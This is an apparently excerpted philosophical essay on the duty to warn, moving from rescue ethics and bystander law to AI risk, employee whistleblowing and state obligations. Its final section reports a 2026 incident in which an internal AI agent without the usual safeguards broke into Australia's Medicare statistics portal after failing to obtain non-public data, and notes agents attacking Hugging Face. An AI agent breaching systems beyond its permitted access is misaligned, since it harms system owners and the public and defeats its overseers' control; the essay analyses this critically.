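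The political theorist David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, goes further than Thomson and argues that the driver has a right to your help. He thinks rescue is a duty of justice, so others may use reasonable force to make you do it. If Miller can't swim and a strong swimmer on the same beach idly watches someone drown, Miller may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. He also denies that Singer's principle explains the duty, which he thinks comes from the direct encounter between a person in danger and a person who can help. In his view, a man on his way to oversee famine relief must still stop for the drowning child, even if he misses the weekly plane and more people die as a result.

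### Strangers who are far away

Imagine you are at home, watching live video from a road camera a thousand miles away. You see a car heading for a missing bridge, and a button on your screen would set off a siren beside the road.

Singer thinks you have as much reason to help a distant stranger as a near one. Pummer agrees, and gives the example of a hiker who learns from a digital map that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger on the other side of a wall. She can move a bulldozer into the boulder's path by paying through her phone. Pummer argues that if she must pay when the stranger is ten feet away, she must also pay when he is a thousand miles away.

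Miller accepts that distance has no moral importance in itself, but says that closeness usually comes with other things that do. A victim close by often depends entirely on one person, and the two may exchange words or looks. Miller also thinks that because we claim some control over the space around us, we should take some responsibility for harm that happens there. He thinks we normally have only a reason to help distant people, not an enforceable duty, because a duty to everyone in danger anywhere could severely limit our freedom. He allows for exceptions, such as a drone operator who spots someone in danger when no other drone is in the area.

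Sinclair offers a third answer, that the duty depends on whether someone has engaged with another person's plight. In his example, George is in New York and dials a wrong number, reaching Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who collapses with a ruptured aneurysm while they are talking. George must call an ambulance, even though Roman is far away and out of sight. By contrast, a cyclist might not notice a five-year-old who is about to fall into a river and ride straight past him. She was close enough to save him, but she didn't do the same thing as someone who watches a child drown and walks on.

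Sinclair himself raises an obvious reply, that failing to engage can also be wrong. Someone might stop reading about AI to avoid having to mention it to her family. Miller discusses a similar person, who avoids places where he might have to rescue somebody. Miller calls this person "something of a moral louse" but denies that he has wronged the people he might have saved.

I would press the button in the camera case, and I suspect that most people would think they had to. -- 

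Distance itself doesn't seem to matter. But the camera case is compelling partly because there is one car on the screen and you can see what will happen to it. Someone who worries about AI has no such view of the people she might tell, except those she meets.

### When other people could also help

Miller thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty belongs first to the group, whose members must share it fairly. Suppose five swimmers are on a beach and five people are drowning, so each swimmer should save one. Four swimmers walk away. Miller says the fifth still has a duty of justice to save one person, not all five. She may also have a humanitarian duty to save the others, but nobody may force her to, and those she leaves can't complain that she wronged them. He compares her to a man who borrows a car with a friend and damages it. If the friend won't pay his half of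 the repair, the man still doesn't owe the whole bill.

Critics ask why the fifth person should owe a drowning person less because the other four do nothing. Miller replies that principles of justice tell us how to act on the assumption that others will follow them too. Pummer sides with the critics. In his boulder example, many other people could pay for the bulldozer, but the hiker is certain that none will. He thinks she has the same reason to pay as if no one else could.

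Stephanie Collins, in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, distinguishes people who are well placed to help from the person who is best placed, whose duty is stronger. In one example, Ash has broken his leg, and his housemate Brandy could most easily drive him to hospital, but she is callous and won't stop watching television. Brandy's unwillingness doesn't remove her duty, but their neighbour Cara, who knows about it, should treat it as a fact about the situation, like a blocked road. Cara is then the best placed person who will help, and has a strong duty to drive Ash herself.

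These views differ less in practice than they seem to. Miller, Pummer and Collins all think a person has strong reason to help when others won't and helping requires little sacrifice. Miller differs from the other two mainly on whether the victim has a right to that help, and whether anyone may force the person to give it.

### What counts as a small cost

Collins counts costs to the person being helped as well as to the helper. A clumsy swimmer might rescue a child but give him a concussion. Similarly, a driver who hears a sudden scream might swerve into a ditch, so a bystander should wave him down calmly if there is time. Collins subtracts benefits from costs for both people, and thinks there is no duty to help if the net cost is too high.

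Collins also counts the loss of someone else's better help as a drawback. Suppose a police officer with a lamp is about to step into the road, but the driver turns to look at you instead, so your warning displaces a clearer one. She thinks this kind of drawback weakens a duty to help but doesn't cancel it. It gives people who know little about a danger a reason to let someone better informed speak first, if that person is actually going to speak.

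Pummer gives less guidance about how much a person must sacrifice to warn others. A reviewer of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains that he never says how strong a permitting reason must be to defeat a requiring one. A moment of awkwardness clearly can't excuse you from warning the driver, but a serious risk of death probably can. A researcher who would lose her job for speaking about AI falls somewhere in between, and she can't tell where from Pummer's distinction.

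### What the law requires of bystanders

Judges in English-speaking countries have generally held that a bystander may legally do nothing, which lawyers call the no-duty rule. *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn* (Bachar, 2024) quotes a New Hampshire court's 1898 example of a man beside a railway who sees a two-year-old on the track. The court said that he could save the child in complete safety and that "the instincts of humanity require him to do so", but that he would owe no damages if he didn't.

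The rule is poor evidence against a moral duty, since the judges who stated it thought the man should save the child. They worried about turning that moral judgement into law. Other lawmakers have been more willing to do so. In Germany, a person who fails to help in an emergency can go to prison for up to a year, unless helping would put him in serious danger or conflict with other important duties. American legislators, like Thomson, seem more willing to require a phone call than a rescue. Bachar reports that twenty-nine states require bystanders in some circumstances to alert the police or give help, but that only Vermont and Rhode Island demand physical assistance.

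The best-known exception to the no-duty rule concerns a warning. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar but let him go when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Poddar later killed Tarasoff, and her parents sued, complaining that nobody had warned them or their daughter. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

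Courts have rarely extended this duty beyond medicine. They have mostly refused to apply it to clergy and universities, and have been cautious with lawyers. In *Hawkins v. King County* (1979), a Washington State court found that a lawyer had no duty to warn people about his client because, unlike Tarasoff, they already knew of the risk.

Bachar argues that judges tend to look for four things, usually without saying so:

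- **Expertise:** the person has professional knowledge that helps her judge the danger.
- **Certainty:** she has credible information that harm is likely.
- **Cost:** a warning would burden her little compared with the harm it might prevent.
- **Position of power or special capacity:** her role, or her relationship with the dangerous person, makes her unusually able to warn.

Bachar would drop the requirement of expertise. A former employer needs no training in psychology to know that a man harassed his colleagues, and can warn his next employer without betraying a patient's trust. She calls people with credible, nonpublic information about future harm "informed bystanders", and offers two ways for the law to require warnings from them. The bolder way is to reverse the no-duty rule, so that courts would presume a duty to warn unless the circumstances weighed against it. She defends this by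 appealing to solidarity, and also to self-interest, since each of us would want others to tell us about a danger. The more modest way is to keep the rule but extend its existing exceptions to people such as former employers and spouses.

Even Bachar hesitates to place a legal duty on ordinary colleagues who happen to know something. She says it might expose too many people to lawsuits, though these colleagues may still have a moral duty to speak.

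An AI executive with worrying test results would meet most of Bachar's conditions, and may have further duties because the company helps create the danger. A lay person who has read about AI in a newspaper would meet few of them. She has no special position and her information is public, so she isn't an informed bystander. The law therefore offers little precedent for requiring her to warn people about AI. It also offers little precedent for requiring her to warn the driver at the bridge, yet she plainly ought to.

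### From the bridge to AI

Suppose you have only overheard two engineers arguing about the bridge, and haven't seen a gap yourself. One thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will collapse under the next car, and the other thinks it is sound. You should still stop the driver, because he would surely accept a minute's delay to hear about a one-in-ten chance of death. But you should tell him what each engineer said rather than shout that the bridge is out, and he may then reasonably drive on.

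You may also be unsure whether a warning will work. Collins thinks that the more is at stake, the smaller the chance of success needs to be for you to have a duty to act. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, a person who could fire a rocket at it might have to do so even if it would probably miss. Pummer similarly thinks that a requiring reason to help gets weaker as the chance of failure rises, but doesn't disappear. So you can have a duty to warn people about AI even if you are unsure both that the danger is real and that a warning would help. How probable the danger must be is a harder question, which comes up again in the discussion of disagreement among experts.

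With AI, there are billions of people to warn instead of one driver. Each warning is quick, but spending ten minutes with each of ten thousand people would take most of a working year. Collins thinks we should add up such burdens across all the people we could help. If only Peter can rescue a hundred drowning children, but he will become dangerously cold after ten, he must still rescue ten, even though he can't save them all. Likewise, a person who can't tell everyone about AI may still have to tell some people. Because they have some choice about whom to tell, the duty looks at this point like an imperfect one.

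Warning many people can also take no more effort than warning one. At the bridge, you could put up a sign instead of stopping every car. A researcher can publish an article, and a layperson can write to a newspaper. Singer and Pummer would count all the readers who might benefit. Miller and Sinclair would find a clearer duty to warn when a friend describes her plans and the listener thinks of AI but says nothing.

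Other people are already giving warnings. A driver who has heard about the bridge and understood no longer needs yours. The court in *Hawkins* reasoned similarly. Most people have now heard that AI might be dangerous, so repeating only that may tell them nothing new.

But a second warning can still help after the first, unlike a second swimmer after a child has been pulled from the water. A driver who took the first shout for a prank may believe the second. This depends on what the second person knows. If ten people on the bank are all repeating what one of them said, the driver still has only one witness. A researcher who has tested a system herself adds evidence. A lay person who passes on a headline doesn't, but a sister who distrusts scientists and journalists may listen to her. That may make her the best person to warn her sister, even though thousands of people know more about AI.

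When other people are also giving warnings, someone has a reason to check whether her listener has already heard and whether she has anything to add. But that doesn't excuse her from warning him if everyone else is also assuming that somebody has told him.

### When nobody can escape alone

The driver at the bridge could save himself by braking, but most people can't do anything comparable about AI. No reader of Jurkovic's letter can slow AI development by herself.

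A coach carrying sixty people toward the missing bridge illustrates the difference this makes. The doors are locked, and the driver will ignore one worried passenger but stop if thirty demand it. You know about the bridge, but the woman beside you doesn't. If you tell her, she still can't get off, so the premise that a warning would let her avoid the danger is false, at least if she acts alone.

Your warning might still help the passengers to act together. Telling one of them won't stop the coach, but nobody can join a demand without knowing what it is for. A passenger who would gladly stand up as one of thirty may not want to stand up alone. A public announcement could therefore achieve more than sixty private warnings, because everyone who heard it would know that the others had heard it too. The Center for AI Safety had a similar aim in publishing its 2023 statement.

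Miller thinks that when a rescue needs several people, their first duty is to coordinate, and the passengers can't coordinate until somebody tells them about the bridge. But he is thinking of people who are physically together. He warns against stretching the duty of rescue to problems such as global poverty, where the main question is who is responsible for doing what, and he would presumably say the same about AI.

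One conversation will almost certainly change nothing on a national scale, but the benefit if it did would be enormous. To use invented figures, suppose a country has 100 million people. A conversation with one neighbour raises the chance of an effective safety law by one in a billion, and the law would reduce the chance that everyone in the country dies by one percentage point. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected saving of one thousandth of a life. If the conversation takes ten minutes, saving one life in expectation would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

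That seems well worth ten minutes of a decent person's time. But if the conversation has a thousand times less influence, saving the same life would take about eighty years of full-time work. If the conversation makes a bad law more likely, it does harm. Nobody knows the true figure, so whether decency requires a warning for the sake of joint action depends heavily on whether public concern leads to good policy.

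The two cases also differ in who is owed the warning. At the bridge, you owe it to the driver because it would save him. When you tell your neighbour about AI to help pass a law, she benefits only as one of 100 million people, and you could have told somebody else instead. If you don't tell her, she can't reasonably say that you left her to die. She could complain that you did nothing for any of those people, but so could anyone else in the country.

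She would have a more personal complaint if the news would have changed her plans. The woman on the coach can fasten her seat belt and ring her son, even if the coach never stops. Someone who takes AI risk seriously might visit her brother in Australia this year instead of waiting until she retires. The emergency supplies that Jurkovic recommends could help a household through a disruption, but not through human extinction.

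Scanlon's principle of helpfulness fits this kind of warning well, because listeners can use the information even if it doesn't save them. The duty is strongest towards people whose plans the speaker knows, and it depends on the odds of catastrophe. Most people have little reason to rearrange their lives over a one percent chance this century, but many would want to if there were an even chance by 2030. A speaker who leaves the odds vague gives listeners very little to plan with, and could lead them to spend savings they turn out to need.

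Finally, suppose the woman can do nothing. The driver won't stop, her seat has no belt, and her phone is dead. Some people would still want to know, because they might want to pray, be angry with the driver, or not spend their last minutes discussing the hotel. Others would much rather not know. Doctors face a similar choice with incurable patients, but a patient has consulted her doctor and can ask how much he knows, while the woman on the coach has asked you nothing and doesn't know there is anything to ask.

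Hendrycks seems to appeal to this last kind of value when he says that the public deserves to know the stakes. Diogenes might object that the public equally deserves to know the nature of the gods, but the woman's own death concerns her more closely than theology does, and she surely seems to have some claim to hear about it. But her claim is weaker than that of the driver at the bridge, because he will die if you stay silent and she will die either way. Since she may prefer not to know, you could first say that you have heard something bad about the road ahead and ask whether she wants to hear it.

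## What developers, their employees and governments owe in addition

Suppose a road crew, rather than a flood, had made the hole in the bridge. The crew took up the middle of the deck to replace it, then went home at dusk without putting out a barrier. Both the crew and a passer-by ought to warn drivers. A passer-by would be excused if warning them was dangerous or very expensive, but the crew's foreman would not. He can't excuse himself by saying that the nearest barriers were two hours away or that hiring them would have taken all the profit, because he shouldn't have made the hole unless he was able and willing to warn people about it.

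A company that builds dangerous AI systems has an additional duty to inform the public about the risk because it creates that risk. Its employees share this duty because they helped build the systems, and the government has one because it is responsible for public safety.

### Why making a danger changes what one owes

Ross listed the duty not to injure others separately from beneficence, and thought it was generally the stricter of the two. But even if a driver braked in time and got home unhurt, the foreman would still have wronged him by risking his life. Some philosophers, such as David McCarthy in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), conclude that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of harm by others.

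Taken literally, that right would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at some risk, and no driver can get consent from them all. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians put up with a little danger from other people's cars, and in return they get buses, ambulances and the chance to drive too.

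The drivers at the bridge gain something from roadworks too, but not from roadworks without barriers. An AI company would have to show that the people it endangers get a fair bargain, and they can't object to a bad bargain they haven't heard of, so it owes them information about the risk. But informing them doesn't make an excessive risk acceptable. If the foreman puts up a sign but leaves the hole open for a year on the only road to the hospital, he still wrongs the people who live there.

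A company can no longer use harm to itself as an excuse for not warning the public, but it should still consider whether a warning would harm other people. For example, if a laboratory discovers that its system can explain how to make a nerve agent, it should tell the public that the system has this ability but not publish the explanation.

### Häggström's taxi driver

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks us to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with our two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

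Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He notes three differences. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. AI could do far more good and kill far more people. The driver asked his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference makes Altman's obligation to hold back even stronger than the driver's.

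Häggström is right about the first difference only if the unknown chance of catastrophe might well be high. He agrees that a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance would not be worth discussing, but he puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages. Other experts think it is tiny. His more modest claim that developers should have to show a model is safe before they release it is easier to accept, because they chose to build the model and know the most about it.

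The second difference could instead favor taking the risk. If your father were having a heart attack in the back seat and the hospital were across the canal, you might well tell the driver to jump. Someone with an incurable disease might feel the same about AI, which could do far more for her than save five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction because AI might rescue humanity from other dangers.

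But the heart attack also shows why the driver has to ask, because he can't tell who is dying and who just wants to get home. People differ in what they have to gain and in how much risk they will accept, so Altman might have judged the odds perfectly and still have had no right to decide for everyone else. The third difference therefore supports Häggström's conclusion most strongly.

OpenAI did release GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the company was entitled to take the risk, just as landing the jump wouldn't show that the driver was entitled to attempt it.

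The risk also accumulates across releases. Häggström points out that if a 2 percent risk of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model too. If each release carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five of them. Accepting the risk of one release doesn't mean accepting the risk of all of them, so people need to hear about the whole programme as well as the latest model.

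Executives often argue that if they don't build the technology, someone else will. Häggström thinks this explains their behaviour without excusing it. Even if the argument justifies building the technology, it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the risks. If reckless competitors are forcing a careful company to hurry, that pressure adds to the risk, and the company should tell the public about it too.

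Häggström also describes a precedent from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the project's physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and, in a report dated 1946, judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Nobody outside the project had any say or even knew about the question. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a similar doubt, writing in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, and that these risks needed further research. OpenAI was therefore more open than the Manhattan Project, but readers of its report had no more power to stop the release than the people of New Mexico had to stop the test.

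### Why telling people is not the same as asking them

Older arguments about dangerous jobs provide a model for what AI companies owe. *The Right To Know In The Workplace* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1982) described a growing consensus that workers have a right to know about health hazards at work, and that there is a matching moral obligation to tell them. American federal agencies had told the Senate the same in 1977, and in 1980 the government's workplace safety regulator guaranteed workers access to their medical and exposure records. *Inventing the Right to Know* (Derickson, 2016) traces the idea to Herbert Abrams, a public health official who campaigned for it in the 1950s, and credits a later movement with winning workers unprecedented access to hazard information in the 1980s.

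Employers had warned workers long before that, but often for the worse reason that a warning protected the employer from lawsuits. Under nineteenth-century common law, a worker who knew about a danger and took the job anyway had accepted the risk, so he could not sue if it injured him.

An accident at a steel foundry in South Chicago shows why a warning should not be treated as consent. *The Case of the Burnside Foundry* (Gibson, 1984) reprints a newspaper account from 1979. On 14 February the company sent six men home because they refused to work near pools of water on the furnace floor. Everyone knew that molten steel would explode if it touched the water. The men came back the next day, and the company said it would remove the water. On 16 February a jammed ladle spilled steel into the water. The explosion burned twenty workers, four of whom died.

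The workers at Burnside knew about the danger but could not refuse it without losing their pay, and perhaps their jobs. Gibson argues that informed consent to a danger at work requires both information about it and an effective right to refuse. Employers feared that workers would abuse such a right, but she reports that in Saskatchewan, which had one, the authorities judged all of 1,500 refusals legitimate.

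Even a fully candid AI developer doesn't have the public's consent to the risks it creates. A steelworker can at least look for another job, but no one can leave a world that contains advanced AI. Even if a company publishes all its test results, people who are horrified by them face the same risk as people who have never heard of the company.

Häggström thinks it is impossible to give everyone a right to refuse, because one objector could then stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would end. But if people have no veto, some of them will face risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent at all. Häggström concludes that informed consent suits patients better than whole societies. In his view, AI companies need democratic consent instead, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand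 it, and he says we have neither.

This gives the public a reason unrelated to personal safety to want information. A voter may be unable to protect herself from the danger that a failed safety test reveals, but she needs to know about the failure to judge whether the company should continue. It is less clear whose votes would be enough. The leading companies are mostly American, and an American election gives a farmer in Bangladesh no say, though he would be in as much danger as anyone in California. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Even those agreements would give the farmer only as much say as his own government gives him.

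### What Amodei says, and why some people distrust it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has talked more than most executives about a duty to be open. In May 2025 he told an interviewer that the producers of AI have a duty to be honest about what is coming, by which he mainly meant lost jobs. In January 2026 he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on a wider range of dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he is optimistic only if AI leaders and governments are candid with people and take the threats more seriously. He listed AI companies among the risks because they could use their products to brainwash enormous numbers of users. He also warned that AI can make so much money that it is very hard to restrain at all.

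Amodei gave two reasons for candour in a post that August. "Honesty is the right thing on the merits," he wrote, and it is no worse for public trust than ignoring risks that people instinctively know to be real. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, points out that Amodei had recently softened his warnings about jobs, and that Altman had made a similar change, as both their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. A change of mind might explain this as well as the share sales. But if honesty is right on the merits, Amodei has to say what he believes even when it frightens investors.

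His two reasons are both about honesty, and neither addresses Häggström's complaint that executives are risking people's lives without permission. If the taxi driver calls out the exact odds as he accelerates towards the gap, he is being honest, but he still doesn't have his passengers' permission to take the risk.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, makes almost the opposite complaint, that AI executives talk about catastrophe too much. He compares them with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better trick, which is to warn that their products might one day end civilisation. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look trivial and suggests that only the executives can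 control what they have made. He notes that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 didn't observe it themselves. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, then seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves.

Even if Kayser-Bril is right about the motive, the warnings could still be true. A man selling burglar alarms may tell you about six break-ins on your street this year because he wants your money, but they may still have happened, and you could check with the police or the neighbours. Hinton and Bengio, who have no AI products to sell, say much the same thing as the executives. Kayser-Bril also offers little direct evidence of the motive, and thinks it more likely that executives took up a useful story than that they planned the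 strategy together. His comparison with cigarette makers is awkward too, since they lied by saying that their product might be safe, not by warning that it was dangerous.

A speaker who stands to gain from a warning still has to do more to support it than one who doesn't. If the alarm salesman gives you the dates and addresses of burglaries, you can check them, and his motive hardly matters. A developer who publishes test results and lets outsiders repeat the tests likewise asks for much less trust than one who only says he is frightened.

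Kayser-Bril's criticism of what executives leave out is stronger. A company owes people an account of all the serious risks it imposes on them. If it warns about extinction but not about a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, it hasn't told those women what they needed to know, even if what it says about extinction is true.

### What employees may reveal

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar. Five signatories still worked at the companies, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name.

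They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that nobody else knows.
2. They have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.
3. So until governments oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
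4. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring them.
5. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help enough, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries the signatories is legal.

They asked the companies for four promises. The first was not to use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay already earned. Journalists had revealed a few weeks earlier that former staff who criticised OpenAI could lose their shares under its exit agreements. The second was to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. The third was to let employees speak openly about risks as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth, and the most contentious, was not to retaliate against anyone who published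 confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

The employees had signed contracts promising to keep secrets, and in Ross's view a promise creates a real duty. But suppose the foreman at the bridge makes his crew swear not to tell anyone about the hole. A labourer who then waves down a car has broken his word, but the foreman can hardly complain, since he should have told the driver himself. Likewise, a company that owes the public a warning can't free itself from that duty by getting its staff to promise silence. The promise still binds them to keep secret what the company has no duty to disclose, such as the design of its next model or its customers' data.

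The signatories accept most of this. They say employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should begin with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. But a worried engineer and her employer are likely to disagree about whether a process is adequate or has failed, and she has to decide before any court rules. She may also be wrong about the danger, having seen one alarming test and not the ten that explained it. That possibility is a good argument for letting her take the evidence to a regulator who can ask for the other ten, but a weaker argument for keeping her silent.

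Lawmakers have since acted on some of the letter's requests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the Act covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company, so it gives no new protection to an engineer who goes to a newspaper. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities fail to act on a report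 or when the public is in imminent danger, but it covers only breaches of rules. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that proposed wider protection for AI workers across the United States.

### What governments owe

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that private companies have no direct obligations under human rights law, although United Nations principles encourage them to respect human rights. States must refrain from killing people, and they also have positive duties to protect life, which include regulating dangerous activities that others carry out.

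In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated forty women's right to respect for private and family life. The women lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory in Manfredonia, where an accident in 1976 had released arsenic and put 150 people in hospital. The authorities never gave them the information they needed to judge what they and their families risked by staying in the town. The Court declined to base its ruling on freedom of expression, which it said did not oblige a state to collect and publish information on its own initiative.

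*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a father and son who lived near a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare. In January 2000 a dam there burst and released a huge quantity of water containing cyanide. The son had asthma, and the family couldn't prove that the plant had made it worse. The Court still ruled against Romania, because the state had failed to assess the risks properly or to inform people living nearby. The Court relied partly on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm.

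*Tătar* looks especially useful for AI because nobody can prove the size of the danger. The Court decided it, like *Guerra*, under the right to private and family life, although Druzin and colleagues use it, among other cases, to argue that states must regulate AI under the right to life. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a better precedent for the right to life. Experts had warned the authorities two years before a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed thirty-nine people, and the Court stressed that the public has a right to information about such dangers.

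Extending these rulings to AI faces several obstacles. The people of Manfredonia knew which factory threatened them and could have moved away if they had been given the right information, but nobody can move away from an AI system that might kill everyone. Courts have also disagreed about how definite a danger must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate" risk to a particular person's life. Druzin and colleagues point to a broader approach at the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which has considered threats from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead, but the Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental dangers. Applying precaution to AI is a reasonable proposal, but a court could also reasonably refuse.

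The European Court of Human Rights can also rule only against states that are parties to the European Convention. These include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not the United States.

The rulings fit smaller dangers better. If a government learned that an AI system running a city's water treatment had started to ignore its limits, the residents would be much like the women of Manfredonia. They would be identifiable people with a decision to make, and the government would have the information they needed.

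AI companies usually hold the information about their systems' risks. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety tests, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to governments, to other developers who do the same, and to independent experts. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as plans for training new models. The general public would not receive the reports. There are good reasons to keep some of this information confidential, since a description of a security flaw can show people how to exploit it. But if people are to have a say in the risks they run, one of the recipients has to tell them what the reports contain.

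### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 tested both a company and a government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

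Documents that the government released on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
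| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI says it didn't know about the breach until August, when it was reviewing billions of past agent runs. It had begun the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI chose to run that many agents, some of them without the usual safeguards, so it had to check what they did, even though one bad run among billions is easy to miss.

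OpenAI's silence over the next twenty-nine days is harder to defend. By 12 August it knew about a security hole in a government server, and the agency responsible for the server didn't. Anyone else who found the hole in those weeks could have used it. A two-sentence warning would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline, as it did within hours of confirming the problem. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the response "not good enough". He said OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner, and had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

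He was right to concede this. Even a person who has only overheard two engineers arguing about a bridge should pass on what she heard, and OpenAI had far better evidence. It could have written that it believed one of its agents had entered the server, that it didn't yet know how much the agent had seen, and that it would write again in a week.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the breach. It emailed an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and nobody noticed the message for almost thirty-six hours. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the notification, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman could have told Marles at that meeting if he already knew about the breach.

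In OpenAI's favour, it looked for the breach and reported it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's duty to speak was stronger because no one else was likely to reveal it. But treating companies harshly for reporting late could teach others not to report at all.

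The government was also slow. It told the public two weeks after OpenAI's email arrived and nine days after taking the portal offline. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy made sense while the security hole was open, because an announcement would have invited other attackers. This reason was much weaker once the portal was offline, though investigators were still checking what else the agent had accessed.

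Australians had grounds to complain about the delay, even though ministers called the impact minor and nobody could have protected themselves by hearing sooner. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, and the agent did it while looking up statistics. Even a minor breach matters if it reveals that an AI system can do something people didn't expect. Australians needed to know about it to judge how far to let such systems into their lives, and they had the same claim to that information as Häggström's voters.

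On 10 November the government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new regulator, mandatory safety standards and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law. The police's stated reason for not investigating was instead that nobody had formally reported a crime.

An OpenAI engineer who wanted to alert Australia in August would have had very little legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower law would not have helped her, because she would have been reporting something apparently legal. California's new Act would probably not have covered her either, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

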